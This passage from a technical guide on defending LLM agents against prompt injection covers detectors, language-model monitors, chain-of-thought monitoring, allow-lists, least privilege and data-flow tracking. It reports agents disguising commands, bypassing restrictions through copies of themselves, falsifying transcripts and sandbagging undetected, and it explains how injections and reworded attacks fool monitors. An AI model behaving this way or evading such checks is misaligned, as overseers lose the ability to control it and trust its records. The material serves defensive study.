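On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall AUROC, about 0.79, but PIShield mostly detects attacks that fail anyway, while Attention Tracker mostly detects attacks that work. Their training may explain the difference. PIShield was trained to distinguish prompts with and without an injection, and obvious injections are easy to detect and perhaps also easy for the model to resist. Attention Tracker measures whether the injected text influences the reply.

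The shop would care most about attacks that succeed. Someone investigating who is probing the service would also want to know about failed attacks, which is a reason to run both detectors. The J-lens version also reads tokens from the reply, so it can't block an attack before the model starts writing.

Attention Tracker's strong result seems to conflict with Kawasaki and Lee's, but the prompts differed. Gupta and Tembey gave every prompt the same layout, including the harmless ones used for comparison, with the task and the outside content under separate headings. AgentDojo's tool results are longer and messier. Gupta and Tembey warn that detection can depend strongly on the template. Some of their attackers revised injections until the model obeyed, but none could see a detector's score, so the figures don't show how the detectors would fare against someone trying to evade them.

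Probes can also learn shortcuts. Gupta and Tembey cite one study in which probes had partly learned which dataset an example came from, and did much worse on a dataset left out of their training. In another, the length and position of the injected text could explain a probe's high score. An operator that builds a probe should therefore hold back at least one whole source of attacks for the final test.

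### Language models that read an agent's record

Attacks on agents often unfold over dozens of steps, each reasonable by itself. To find them, an operator can use a language model as a monitor that reads the agent's whole record. The monitor's prompt contains the task the agent was supposed to do, a description of the behaviour to look for, and the transcript of messages, tool calls and results. The monitor returns a probability that the behaviour occurred, usually with a short explanation.

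METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested how well monitors catch agents doing secret side tasks. METR gave each agent one of six ordinary software tasks and secretly told it to also complete one of nine side tasks without alerting the monitor. METR set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of runs in which the agent did only its ordinary task, then measured how often the monitors flagged successful side tasks.

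Monitors caught 52% of these GPT-5 runs on average when they could read only its messages and tool calls, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%. The gain may be smaller because METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. Monitors also had less room to improve with Claude, because they already caught more of its runs without the reasoning. These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026. Its original summary still gives a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5.

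The result is encouraging but rough. About six benign runs determined each threshold, and the runs with and without reasoning were not exactly the same set. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI's models read GPT-5's reasoning. METR didn't train the agents to conceal their side tasks, and many revealed them.

Monitors caught more when they were more capable and less when the agent was more capable, so an operator that upgrades only its agent should expect recall to fall. Monitors also often identified a strange action but classified it as a plausible part of the task. A written list of what the agent may do would make this error less likely.

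### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI described the best-known working example in March 2026. Its monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything an internal coding agent saw and did, including tool calls and the full chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, but that figure excludes other uses of OpenAI's models. The most serious cases reach a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

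The monitor examined tens of millions of agent records in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 records. Many of them came from OpenAI's own deliberate attacks, and none reached the highest severity. The monitor detected agents disguising commands, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said the agents seemed overeager to finish their tasks and that it had found no sign of scheming or sabotage.

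The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. This is a useful minimum, but it doesn't measure recall, because employees report only what they notice, and the comparison omits any behaviour that both they and the monitor missed. To estimate recall, OpenAI would need to test the monitor on harmful runs it had planted, including some designed to escape notice.

Thirty minutes is quick for a human review, but an agent can delete files in a second. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they happen.

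If a company uses one of its models to monitor another and both share a hidden goal, the monitor might fail to flag misbehavior. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team accepted this concern and said that the company checks every record several times with different models, including older ones. Older models are less capable monitors, so this mix gives up some accuracy to make the checks more independent.

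### How far a monitor can trust written reasoning

Reading an agent's reasoning is valuable because hard tasks usually require the model to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

OpenAI measures this with a score, defined in *Monitoring Monitorability* as the share of harmful cases a monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 even though it catches every harmful case. At METR's threshold, the rise from 52% to 80% would take the score from 0.49 to 0.76. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the tests behind these measurements in *Open Sourcing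 Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can run them on other models.

The tests need repeating with every new model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes when it does. Charnock and colleagues, who report these findings from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, add that Astra could, when prompted, deliberately underperform in tests without alerting a monitor designed to detect this. That isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it means that a catch rate measured on GPT-5 may be too optimistic for Astra.

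Training can also make reasoning less informative, just as penalising a model for triggering alarms can teach it to avoid triggering them. Anthropic found that, because of a technical error, rewards depended partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of the episodes in one stage of training. An operator should ask its provider whether anything similar happened when the model it rents was trained.

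Suspicious reasoning is thus stronger evidence of a problem than innocent reasoning is of safety. If the shop's agent writes that it will send the order details to the email address on the web page, someone should step in, but the agent could also send the email without writing this first. The shop may also receive only a summary of the reasoning.

### When the text misleads the monitor

A language model used as a monitor has the same weakness as the model it watches, because it can't reliably tell its own instructions from the transcript it is checking. A web page with instructions for the shop's agent can also contain a sentence addressed to its monitor. Determined attackers have at least occasionally defeated text classifiers, systems with probes and language-model monitors. In METR's test at Anthropic, a warning about the attack did not reliably protect the monitor.

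The agent can also produce such text. After hundreds of automated requests for the time, one of OpenAI's internal agents began to write destructive instructions aimed at whoever or whatever was sending the requests, and the monitor had to read those instructions too. OpenAI attributed this behavior to extreme confusion.

The monitor should have no tools, so that text which takes control of it can at worst produce a wrong score. The software that reads the monitor's output should accept only a score in a fixed format, and should treat a missing or malformed answer as a failed check. The monitor's written explanation may repeat hostile text, so if another model reads it, the provenance record should mark it as untrusted.

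A linear probe is harder to manipulate with text because it only computes a weighted sum of a model's hidden states and can't follow instructions. But the hostile text affects those hidden states, so an attacker with a copy of the model can search for wording that produces hidden states the probe scores as harmless.

A transcript can also be false. During the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, some agents made the recorded commands and results differ from the real ones. METR and Redwood Research, who investigated the attack, found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. A monitor can't correct a false record by reading it more carefully, so it needs a second record that the agent can't write to, such as the network's log of connections.

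### When the monitor sees less than the model

Monitors are often smaller than the models they watch, and many can read less text at once. Suppose an agent works with a context of 100,000 tokens and its monitor can read 16,000. If the software truncates the transcript to fit, the monitor reads 16% of it, and an instruction in the other 84% can affect the agent without reaching the monitor.

In METR's experiment, 23% of the runs were too long for the oldest monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR gave each of these a suspicion score of zero, the same score a perfectly innocent run would get. That is reasonable for measuring a monitor's performance but dangerous in a live system. An operator should record such a run as unchecked and either hold the action or send the transcript to a monitor with a longer context. Visible reasoning makes the problem worse because it lengthens the transcript.

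The usual remedy is to split the transcript into overlapping pieces. With pieces of 16,000 tokens that overlap by 2,000, the monitor needs seven runs to cover the 100,000 tokens. The overlap ensures that a short injection appears whole in at least one piece. Overlap doesn't help if an early page supplies a mailbox address and the agent writes to it 60,000 tokens later, because no piece contains both events. To connect them, the software can give the monitor a list of all earlier sources and outgoing addresses along with each piece.

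A monitor can perform badly on a long input even if the input fits in its context window. Google DeepMind's older probes, for example, could process long inputs but performed badly on them. Anthropic capped the exchanges in its probe comparison at 20,000 tokens, so those results don't establish how well the probe works on a 100,000-token record of an agent's actions. A team should test its monitors at the lengths it sees in practice, with the harmful passage at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.

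### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most published detection rates come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attack failed and change it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argued that such adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites it for the claim that human attackers routinely reach 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

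A figure like that usually describes an attacker who can try repeatedly, so it doesn't mean that every attempt works. But because attackers can retry, a low success rate on a fixed test is a poor guide to how long a defence will hold. Anthropic found the same with a monitor that detects cheating during training. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of the known tricks, but when a model could read the monitor's reasoning and rewrite its attempts over several rounds, around 40% of the tricks dropped below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh, since a model in training doesn't see the monitor's reasoning.

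Some newer defences have faced adaptive attacks from the start. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, don't ask whether a page contains an instruction. They ask whether the model intends to follow it. Their system, IntentGuard, works in three steps:

1. It inserts text into the model's reasoning that gets the model to list the instructions it plans to follow, once at the start and again at the end.
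2. It compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the context to find where the instruction came from.
3. If the source is an untrusted passage, it asks the user for confirmation, or removes the passage and runs the model again.

For a 40-word instruction, the second step compares stretches of about 20 words, moving forward five words at a time, and counts a stretch as a match if it shares enough words with the instruction. The third step needs a provenance record.

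In tests on web-browsing tasks, an attacking model that revised its injections succeeded 100% of the time against unprotected Qwen3-32B and 8.5% of the time with IntentGuard. For gpt-oss-20b, IntentGuard lowered the success rate from 72.6% to 10.9%. Kang and colleagues describe both reductions as more than 90%, but the second is about 85%. They report no false alarms on the harmless tasks they tested.

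These are strong results against a serious attack, but the defence's designers also ran the attacks, and outsiders with more time may attack it more successfully. The method also relies on the model listing its intentions honestly and completely, so Astra's control over its written reasoning is a concern here too. It works only where the operator can insert text into the reasoning, which normally means running an open-weight model.

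A buyer considering a vendor's detector learns most by asking whether the attackers who tested it knew how it worked, how many attempts they had and whether they could see its score. Anthropic's test of its final system, in which people spent 1,736 hours attacking it, is more informative than a 99% catch rate on last year's examples.

### A combination for the shop

The shop rents its model, so it can't run probes or attention detectors itself. It can ask the provider which ones it uses and what they look for. They may well look for weapons and cyberattacks, in which case nobody is yet monitoring for refund fraud or stolen addresses.

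The shop can run a text classifier on every message, fetched page and reply. Sending the full record of every conversation to a strong language model would cost much more, so the shop could send only those that the classifier flags or in which the agent sends an email or pays an unusually large refund. If 5.5% of 1,000 daily conversations qualify, the language model reads 55 records a day. It should preferably come from a different model family than the agent, since two models with similar training are more likely to be misled by the same text.

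The shop should then test the combined monitors by attacking them, using its own tools and pages and testers who can see the scores and try again. Some attacks will get through, so the software should also apply fixed permission checks before it pays a refund or sends an email, whatever the monitors' scores.

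## Monitoring and limiting the model's actions

Text on a web page can mislead the shop's agent in many ways, but stealing an order history always requires sending it somewhere. Other software carries out the model's tool calls, so even without identifying what misled the model, it can inspect each request before sending an email, paying a refund or fetching a web address.

A fixed rule at this point also gives the same answer every time, unlike a model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the shop's software permits emails to only ten addresses, an attempt to email any other address fails no matter how many times the attacker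 tries.

### Harm that action checks miss

The agent can cause harm without calling a tool. A page could lead it to tell a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe, or to give out a fraudster's phone number as the refund line. Software can remove unknown links and numbers from replies, but this filter would miss false advice in plain words, so the shop still needs monitors that read the text.

Harm can also come from calls that the shop permits. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections aimed at control flow, which give the agent a different task, from those aimed at data flow, which put false information into the right task. If a control-flow injection makes the agent email a stranger, a rule can catch it because the email is a new kind of action. But if a data-flow injection puts a false delivery note into a refund request, the resulting refund looks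 the same as a legitimate one. To catch this, the shop has to check the claim against evidence that the note's author didn't create, such as a photo of the kettle.

It can also cap the loss. A limit of £100 per refund still allows ten refunds of £90, so the cap should apply to the total for each order and each customer.

### What to record for each action

For every action, including those it refuses, the shop's software should save seven things. Here they are for an email to the courier:

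| Entry | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requested call | Send an email | What the model asked for |
| Arguments | The recipient, subject and full text | Which data would leave, and where it would go |
| Executed call | The software removed an attachment and sent the rest | Whether the software changed, repeated or blocked the request |
| Result | The mail server accepted the message | Whether the action took effect |
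| Credential | The agent's mail account | Whose authority the call used |
| Provenance of the preceding text | The customer's message, a driver's note, a page on kettle faults | Who could have influenced the call |
| Network connections | One connection to the mail server | Whether any traffic lacks a matching call |

Requested and executed calls need separate log entries because they can differ even without an attack. If the payment service responds slowly and the shop's software tries again, a customer could receive two £60 refunds when the model requested only one. The second refund would be missing from a log of the model's requests, and a reviewer who saw only the payments could wrongly conclude that the model asked twice.

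The agent must not be able to write to the network log, so a gateway between the agent and the internet should keep the log. For encrypted connections, the gateway normally records only the destination, the time and the amount of data, unless the shop routes the traffic through a proxy that can decrypt it.

Narisetty and colleagues compare checks on an agent's actions to a reference monitor, a concept from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor must run on every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Many agents would fail the first requirement. For example, if an agent has both an email tool and a command shell, a check inside the email tool misses email sent from the shell. Network connections without a matching tool call reveal such gaps.

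### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the combination behind EchoLeak: private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and could publish changes. When the three come from separate tools made by different companies, no vendor is in a position to notice the combination, so the operator has to look for it.

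A channel for sending data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can load a web address or an image, and any link a user might click, as such channels. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* also describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, in which tiny text on a web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and send them out through its browser.

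The shop's agent has access to order records, web pages and email, so it has the full combination. The rule David C recommends would take away the agent's email tool as soon as it read the courier's note. This would happen in nearly every conversation about a refund, so the shop needs finer controls.

Breaking up the combination prevents only data theft. An agent that can't send data anywhere can still refund the wrong person or cancel an order.

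### Allow-lists

A destination allow-list specifies where an agent may send data, and software blocks data sent anywhere else. The software doesn't interpret the message, so an attacker can't get around the list by rewording or encoding it. The shop might list the courier, its manufacturers and the logged-in customer's address.

The list has to cover every way the agent can send data out, including page fetches, because a web address can carry data. Listing every useful website is impractical, so the software could instead let the agent open only the exact addresses that its search tool returned. This stops the model from composing an address that contains a customer's details, though the choice of page could still reveal a little.

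Each destination must also be safe for everything the agent might send there. A file-sharing site where anyone can open an account is a poor choice. The agent can safely send a logged-in customer's orders to that customer's address, but not other customers' orders.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The shop's order tool could take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore any customer number the model supplies. If the shop has 40,000 customers, this cuts the largest possible theft in one conversation from 40,000 order histories to one. The change costs almost nothing, and the shop should make it before buying a detector.

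Progent sets privileges separately for each task. A language model writes rules about which tools and arguments the user's request calls for, and ordinary code checks every call against them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and other defences against prompt injection, using an automated attacker that rewrote its injections after learning only whether they had worked. Five defences had nearly stopped a fixed set of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent remained effective against the rewritten ones. The attack success rate against PIGuard, a text classifier, rose from zero to 28.0%.

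When Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the model that writes the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is modest evidence, because they tried just one handwritten attack, and its disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They also work for a company that builds security tools on this principle.

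With the protection, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a developer's internal coding agents. An agent with a command shell can do nearly anything its credentials allow, so the developer has to limit it through credentials, file permissions and network restrictions. Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to test whether internal agents can get past these limits.

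### Asking a person

The software can ask someone to approve actions that are rare and hard to reverse. The request should show the recipient and content of the actual call, because the model's description could be wrong. Customers can approve sharing their own data, but a member of staff must approve a refund above the limit.

People stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Suppose the agent sends 300 emails a day and one a month is malicious. An employee who has to approve every email would see one bad request among about 9,000. If only five emails a day go to new recipients and the software asks for approval only for those, the employee would see one bad request among about 150. Narisetty and colleagues add that an attacker can also target the person approving the requests, for instance by making a harmful request look routine.

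Approval works best when someone has already stated what the agent should do. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when users named no action and left the agent to do whatever the outside text called for. A reviewer then has no clear intention to compare the agent's request with. The shop could have customers say whether they want a refund, a replacement or an answer to a question before the agent reads any outside page.

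### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison also proposed a design that uses two models. A planner calls the tools, and a reader with no tools processes untrusted text, which the planner never reads. When a customer asks about a leaking kettle lid, the planner works from the question alone and plans to find a page on kettle faults, have the reader extract the answer and put that answer in the reply. The software passes the answer into the reply without showing it to the planner. A hidden instruction on the page reaches only the reader, which can't send anything.

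*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared this design and an allow-list with defences that depend on the model recognising an attack. The agent had to summarise a web page. The agent's context also contained a fake secret token and a rule against sending the token anywhere except one trusted server. The tools were dummies that only recorded the agent's requests. Each trial used a clean and a poisoned version of the page, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the token safe with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

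Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of openly worded attack to steal a token from GPT-4o, and none worked in 200 trials. They then presented the theft as routine data handling, for example by describing the token as a checksum for the summary. Success rose to 40% overall and to 100% for two of the versions. Four of the five other models also leaked the token much more often, with Gemma 2 9B's rate rising from 22% to 86%. Mistral 7B's rate barely changed, from 26% to 27.5%.

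Success depended heavily on the exact wording. When Rahman and Kim rewrote one of the strongest versions in five ways, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%. They calculate that an attacker who tried three of these wordings would have a 96% chance of at least one success, though five wordings are a small sample.

They compared the defences on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Success of reworded attacks |
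|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for the page's text | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% |

The order of the top three rows is uncertain, because each figure comes from a single run, and two identical runs elsewhere in the study differed by about 8 percentage points. SecAlign did work on the kind of attack it was built for, resisting a standard injection in all 20 control trials, while the unprotected model followed it every time. But it was trained on text tasks, and in this study it had to control a tool.

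Both zero results follow largely from the designs. Rahman and Kim define a leak through a tool as sending the token to an untrusted server, and the allow-list blocks every such request. In the other design, the planner never sees the page and the reader never has the token. But Rahman and Kim also mention one slip by the planner in 100 trials, which conflicts with the 0 out of 100 in their results.

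This design kept 90% of the agent's usefulness, measured by whether the summary named the page's main subjects, which it did in nine of ten runs. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 98%. Summarising is also an easy case, because the plan never depends on what the page contains.

Rahman and Kim also built a guard that searched outgoing messages for the token. When attacks included an instruction for GPT-4o to encode the token first, 50% still succeeded, compared with 56.7% without the guard. An improved guard that could undo common encodings stopped all of these attacks, but an encoding it couldn't undo got through every time. The shop therefore shouldn't rely on searching outgoing emails for order numbers.

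The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the attack rates are a poor guide to current models. Attacks using reworded pages also failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, although Rahman and Kim couldn't tell which safeguard stopped them. An allow-list works the same way whichever model the shop uses.

### Tracking data from source to destination

Even when the planner is separate from the reader, untrusted text can supply the details of a planned action. If the plan includes an email and the reader takes the recipient's address from a web page, the page's author chooses who gets the email. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents this by labeling each value with its source and who may read it. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it and attaches the labels. Before each tool call,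 the interpreter checks them against the operator's policies.

A simple policy for the shop could work as follows. Let $R(v)$ be the set of people who may read a value v. If the program calculates v from other values $v_1$ to $v_n$, then

$$R(v) = R(v_1) \cap R(v_2) \cap \dots \cap R(v_n)$$

so only people who may read all the ingredients may read the result. The shop and the customer may read an order history, and anyone may read a web page. An email that combines the two may therefore go only to the shop or the customer. The interpreter refuses to send it to a mailbox named on the page. Encoding the order history doesn't help the attacker, because the label follows the calculation whatever the text looks like.

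According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as the unprotected agent. CaMeL's designers showed that information could leak through side channels, such as errors an attacker deliberately triggers. At the shop, a program that opened a certain page only for customers with unpaid bills would reveal each such customer to the page's owner, even without sending order data.

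*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes further leaks in CaMeL's tracking and notes that such a guarantee holds only for what the system tracks. The initial labels must also be correct. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES, a related system, treats data as trusted if its label was forgotten. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted is the safer default.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL, adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before running it. Another successor deals with agents that call other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. A hostile instruction in the database couldn't change the plans of the first two. But the coordinator pasted its summary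 of the data into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The multi-CaMeL defense gives each request one channel for instructions and another for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The tests had no data policies switched on, so they measured only whether an attacker could change what the agents did, not how well the labels stop someone from corrupting a permitted action. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the benchmark is too easy to show whether the defense helps that model.

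### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

A plan written before the agent reads anything can't include a step that the agent learns about only while doing the task. For example, a customer might ask the agent to arrange a return, and the agent might then read on the manufacturer's page that the fault must be registered first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so good results on AgentDojo reveal little about how well agents handle them.

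In one test, all 60 tasks required the agent to change its plan. Without any attack, an unprotected agent running GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them. It completed 30.0% with DRIFT, a defence that starts with a plan and checks any departures from it, 6.7% with Progent, and none with CaMeL. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but this means little because the agent completed no tasks.

*DRIFT* (2025) likewise reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDojo's six open-ended tasks, but it shares several authors with *AgentDyn*, so this isn't independent confirmation. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask users for confirmation. CaMeL can normally ask a user to approve an action that depends on untrusted text, so it may complete more tasks when a person is available than it did in the test.

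The loss is smaller with better models. In a separate set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A stronger planner writes better programs, but it still can't plan for an instruction it hasn't seen.

### A page that asks for order histories

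Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent about a leaking lid. The agent finds a page whose hidden text claims that the manufacturer needs the customer's full order history for a safety recall and gives an email address. In the table, each control works alone.

| Control | Effect on the attack | What the shop's log contains | Legitimate task it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | Refuses the email because the address isn't listed | The refused email, its recipient and the pages the agent had read | Writing to a repair firm that the customer has just named |
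| Least privilege | Limits the lookup to the current order, so the email can't contain the full history | A refused request for older orders, then an email to an unfamiliar address | Checking whether the customer bought the same kettle last year |
| Approval for new recipients | Holds the email until an employee decides | The request, the decision and the employee's name | Writing to a new recipient overnight |
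| Planner and reader | The plan has no email step, so the agent never requests one | The plan and the reader's answer | Following a manufacturer's instruction to register a fault first |
| Data tracking | Refuses the email because its recipient may not read order data | The refused email and the source of each argument | Sending order details to a repair firm at the address on its website |

The planner and reader stop the attack most completely but leave the least evidence of it. The log contains no refused call, so the shop may never learn that the page is hostile. The shop should therefore still run a text classifier on the pages its agent reads. The allow-list leaves more evidence, because a refused email gives investigators a recipient and a list of pages to examine.

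If the software refuses an action and returns an ordinary error message, the agent may try another way to finish what it treats as its task, such as putting the order history into a web address. Rahman and Kim tested only single decisions, so their results don't cover an agent that tries again or splits the data across several calls. The shop's software should stop the conversation after a refusal of this kind and pass it to an employee.

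A small shop can sensibly start with least privilege and an allow-list, and require approval for new recipients. The repair firm's email then waits for an employee to approve it instead of failing. Splitting the agent into a planner and a reader requires rebuilding it, which is easier to justify if most customers ask predictable questions.

Instructions on the page can also make the agent ask the customer to email the order history to the "manufacturer". The agent makes no unusual tool call, because the customer sends the data. The shop can prevent this by removing unlisted contact details from replies, but then the agent can't give anyone a repair firm's phone number. If the shop uses a planner and a reader, it can instead restrict the reader's answer to "known fault", "not known" or "unclear", but then the customer learns only that the lid is a known fault, not how to fix it.

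## Setting alarm thresholds and linking events across sessions

Most monitors that read text produce a score, not a yes-or-no answer like a permission check, so someone has to decide which scores are high enough to act on. A small shop could have an employee read the strangest conversations each morning. The problem is harder for a model provider with millions of users, because harmful requests are such a small part of its traffic that most of the requests that even an accurate monitor flags are harmless.

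### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

A reviewer would find one real case in about 112 alarms. More generally, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

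$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For this provider, precision reaches 50% only if f falls to about 0.0009%, or one false alarm per 111,000 harmless exchanges. The original monitor would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half the prompts are attacks. A buyer therefore can't use a vendor's precision figure without knowing the share of attacks in the test.

A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. If it has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it keeps about 86 of the 90 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones, which raises precision to about 46%. At ten minutes per alarm, reading the alarms would take nearly 1,700 hours a day with the first monitor alone and about 31 with both.

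This calculation assumes that the second monitor is as accurate on the first one's false alarms as on ordinary traffic. But those false alarms are unusual exchanges, such as chemistry homework, crime fiction and security training, which may mislead both monitors. If the second monitor flags 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms remain and precision is 4%. If it flags all of them, precision stays below 1%. The provider should therefore measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on exchanges that the first has flagged.

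The second monitor also can't recover the ten harmful exchanges that the first one missed, because it never reads them.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more attacks and creates more false alarms. If reviewing an alarm costs c and missing a harmful exchange costs m, a review is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds c/m. With a £5 review and a £20,000 loss, the cutoff is one in 4,000. A precision below 1% can therefore be acceptable if the provider has enough reviewers and they stay attentive.

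The rule works only if a score of 90% means a 90% chance of harm. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier work which found that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that a simple correction called temperature scaling helps. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. With a constant of 2, a raw score of 4.6 becomes 2.3, and the estimated probability falls from 99% to 91%. The correction doesn't change which exchanges score highest, so it can't improve recall at a given false-positive rate.

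A provider must also correct for the share of attacks in the examples it used to calibrate its scores. Suppose half of those examples were attacks, and 90% of the examples with a score of 90% were attacks. That score then multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. In traffic where one exchange in 100,000 is an attack, the same score means a probability of about 0.009%.

The shop can set a lower threshold than its provider. If it has 1,000 conversations a day and one attempted fraud a week, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about seven false alarms a week. An employee could easily read ten a day, so the shop can lower its threshold until the monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations.

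Measuring very low false-positive rates takes a lot of data. After 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%. The provider would need more than 330,000 such conversations to show that its rate was below 0.0009%.

An operator can also set two thresholds. The software blocks exchanges that score above the higher one and sends those that score between the two to a person or a monitor that uses more compute. Akinrele and Gowda connect this approach to research on classifiers that defer uncertain cases.

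### Blocking, holding and reviewing later

A monitor that blocks a reply during generation can prevent harm, but each false alarm interrupts someone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The later version that begins with a probe would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. On 10 million exchanges a day, the earlier rate would mean 38,000 extra refusals and the later one 5,000. This comparison is rough because the earlier test counted whole conversations rather than exchanges.

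Blocking also causes delays. Suppose the first check takes almost no time, a stronger check takes two seconds, and, as in Anthropic's trial, 5.5% of exchanges need the stronger check. The average delay is 0.11 seconds, but about one exchange in 18 waits the full two seconds.

Reviewing later avoids both problems and lets a strong model read the whole record, but the harm may already have happened. OpenAI aims to get the most serious alerts about its internal agents to a person within 30 minutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review within 30 minutes of an early alarm could interrupt that attack, but a review the next morning would be too late.

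The software can delay some actions, though not streamed text, which users see as it is generated. The shop could wait until the next day to pay a suspicious refund, so that an employee can read the conversation first, and could hold an email to a new recipient for an hour. Honest customers lose a little time, but the shop can still prevent the harm.

Review capacity has to cover large incidents as well as the average day's load. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the incident was so large that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

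### Checking everything or a sample

Running a strong monitor on everything is expensive. If it costs one unit per exchange, a cheap monitor costs 0.01 units and 5.5% of exchanges go on to the strong one, the average cost is

$$0.01 + 0.055 \times 1 = 0.065$$

or 6.5% of the cost of using the strong monitor throughout. With their probe, Cunningham and colleagues saved even more. The disadvantage is that an attack gets through if it fools the cheap monitor. The provider can look for such attacks by running the strong monitor on a small random share of the exchanges that the cheap one passed.

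Checking only a random sample saves money too, but works well only against large campaigns. If a monitor reads a share s of all exchanges, its chance of reading at least one of n exchanges from the same campaign is

$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

With a 1% sample, the chance of reading at least one exchange from a campaign is 1% if the campaign has a single exchange, 63% if it has 100 and 95% if it has 300. The shop couldn't rely on sampling to prevent the theft of a single address. Reading an exchange from a campaign also helps only if something in it looks wrong.

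### What one context cannot show

A model carries nothing from one call to the next unless software stores it and sends it again. An attacker can therefore split a harmful task across many calls, so that neither the model nor a monitor reading one context has evidence of the whole task.

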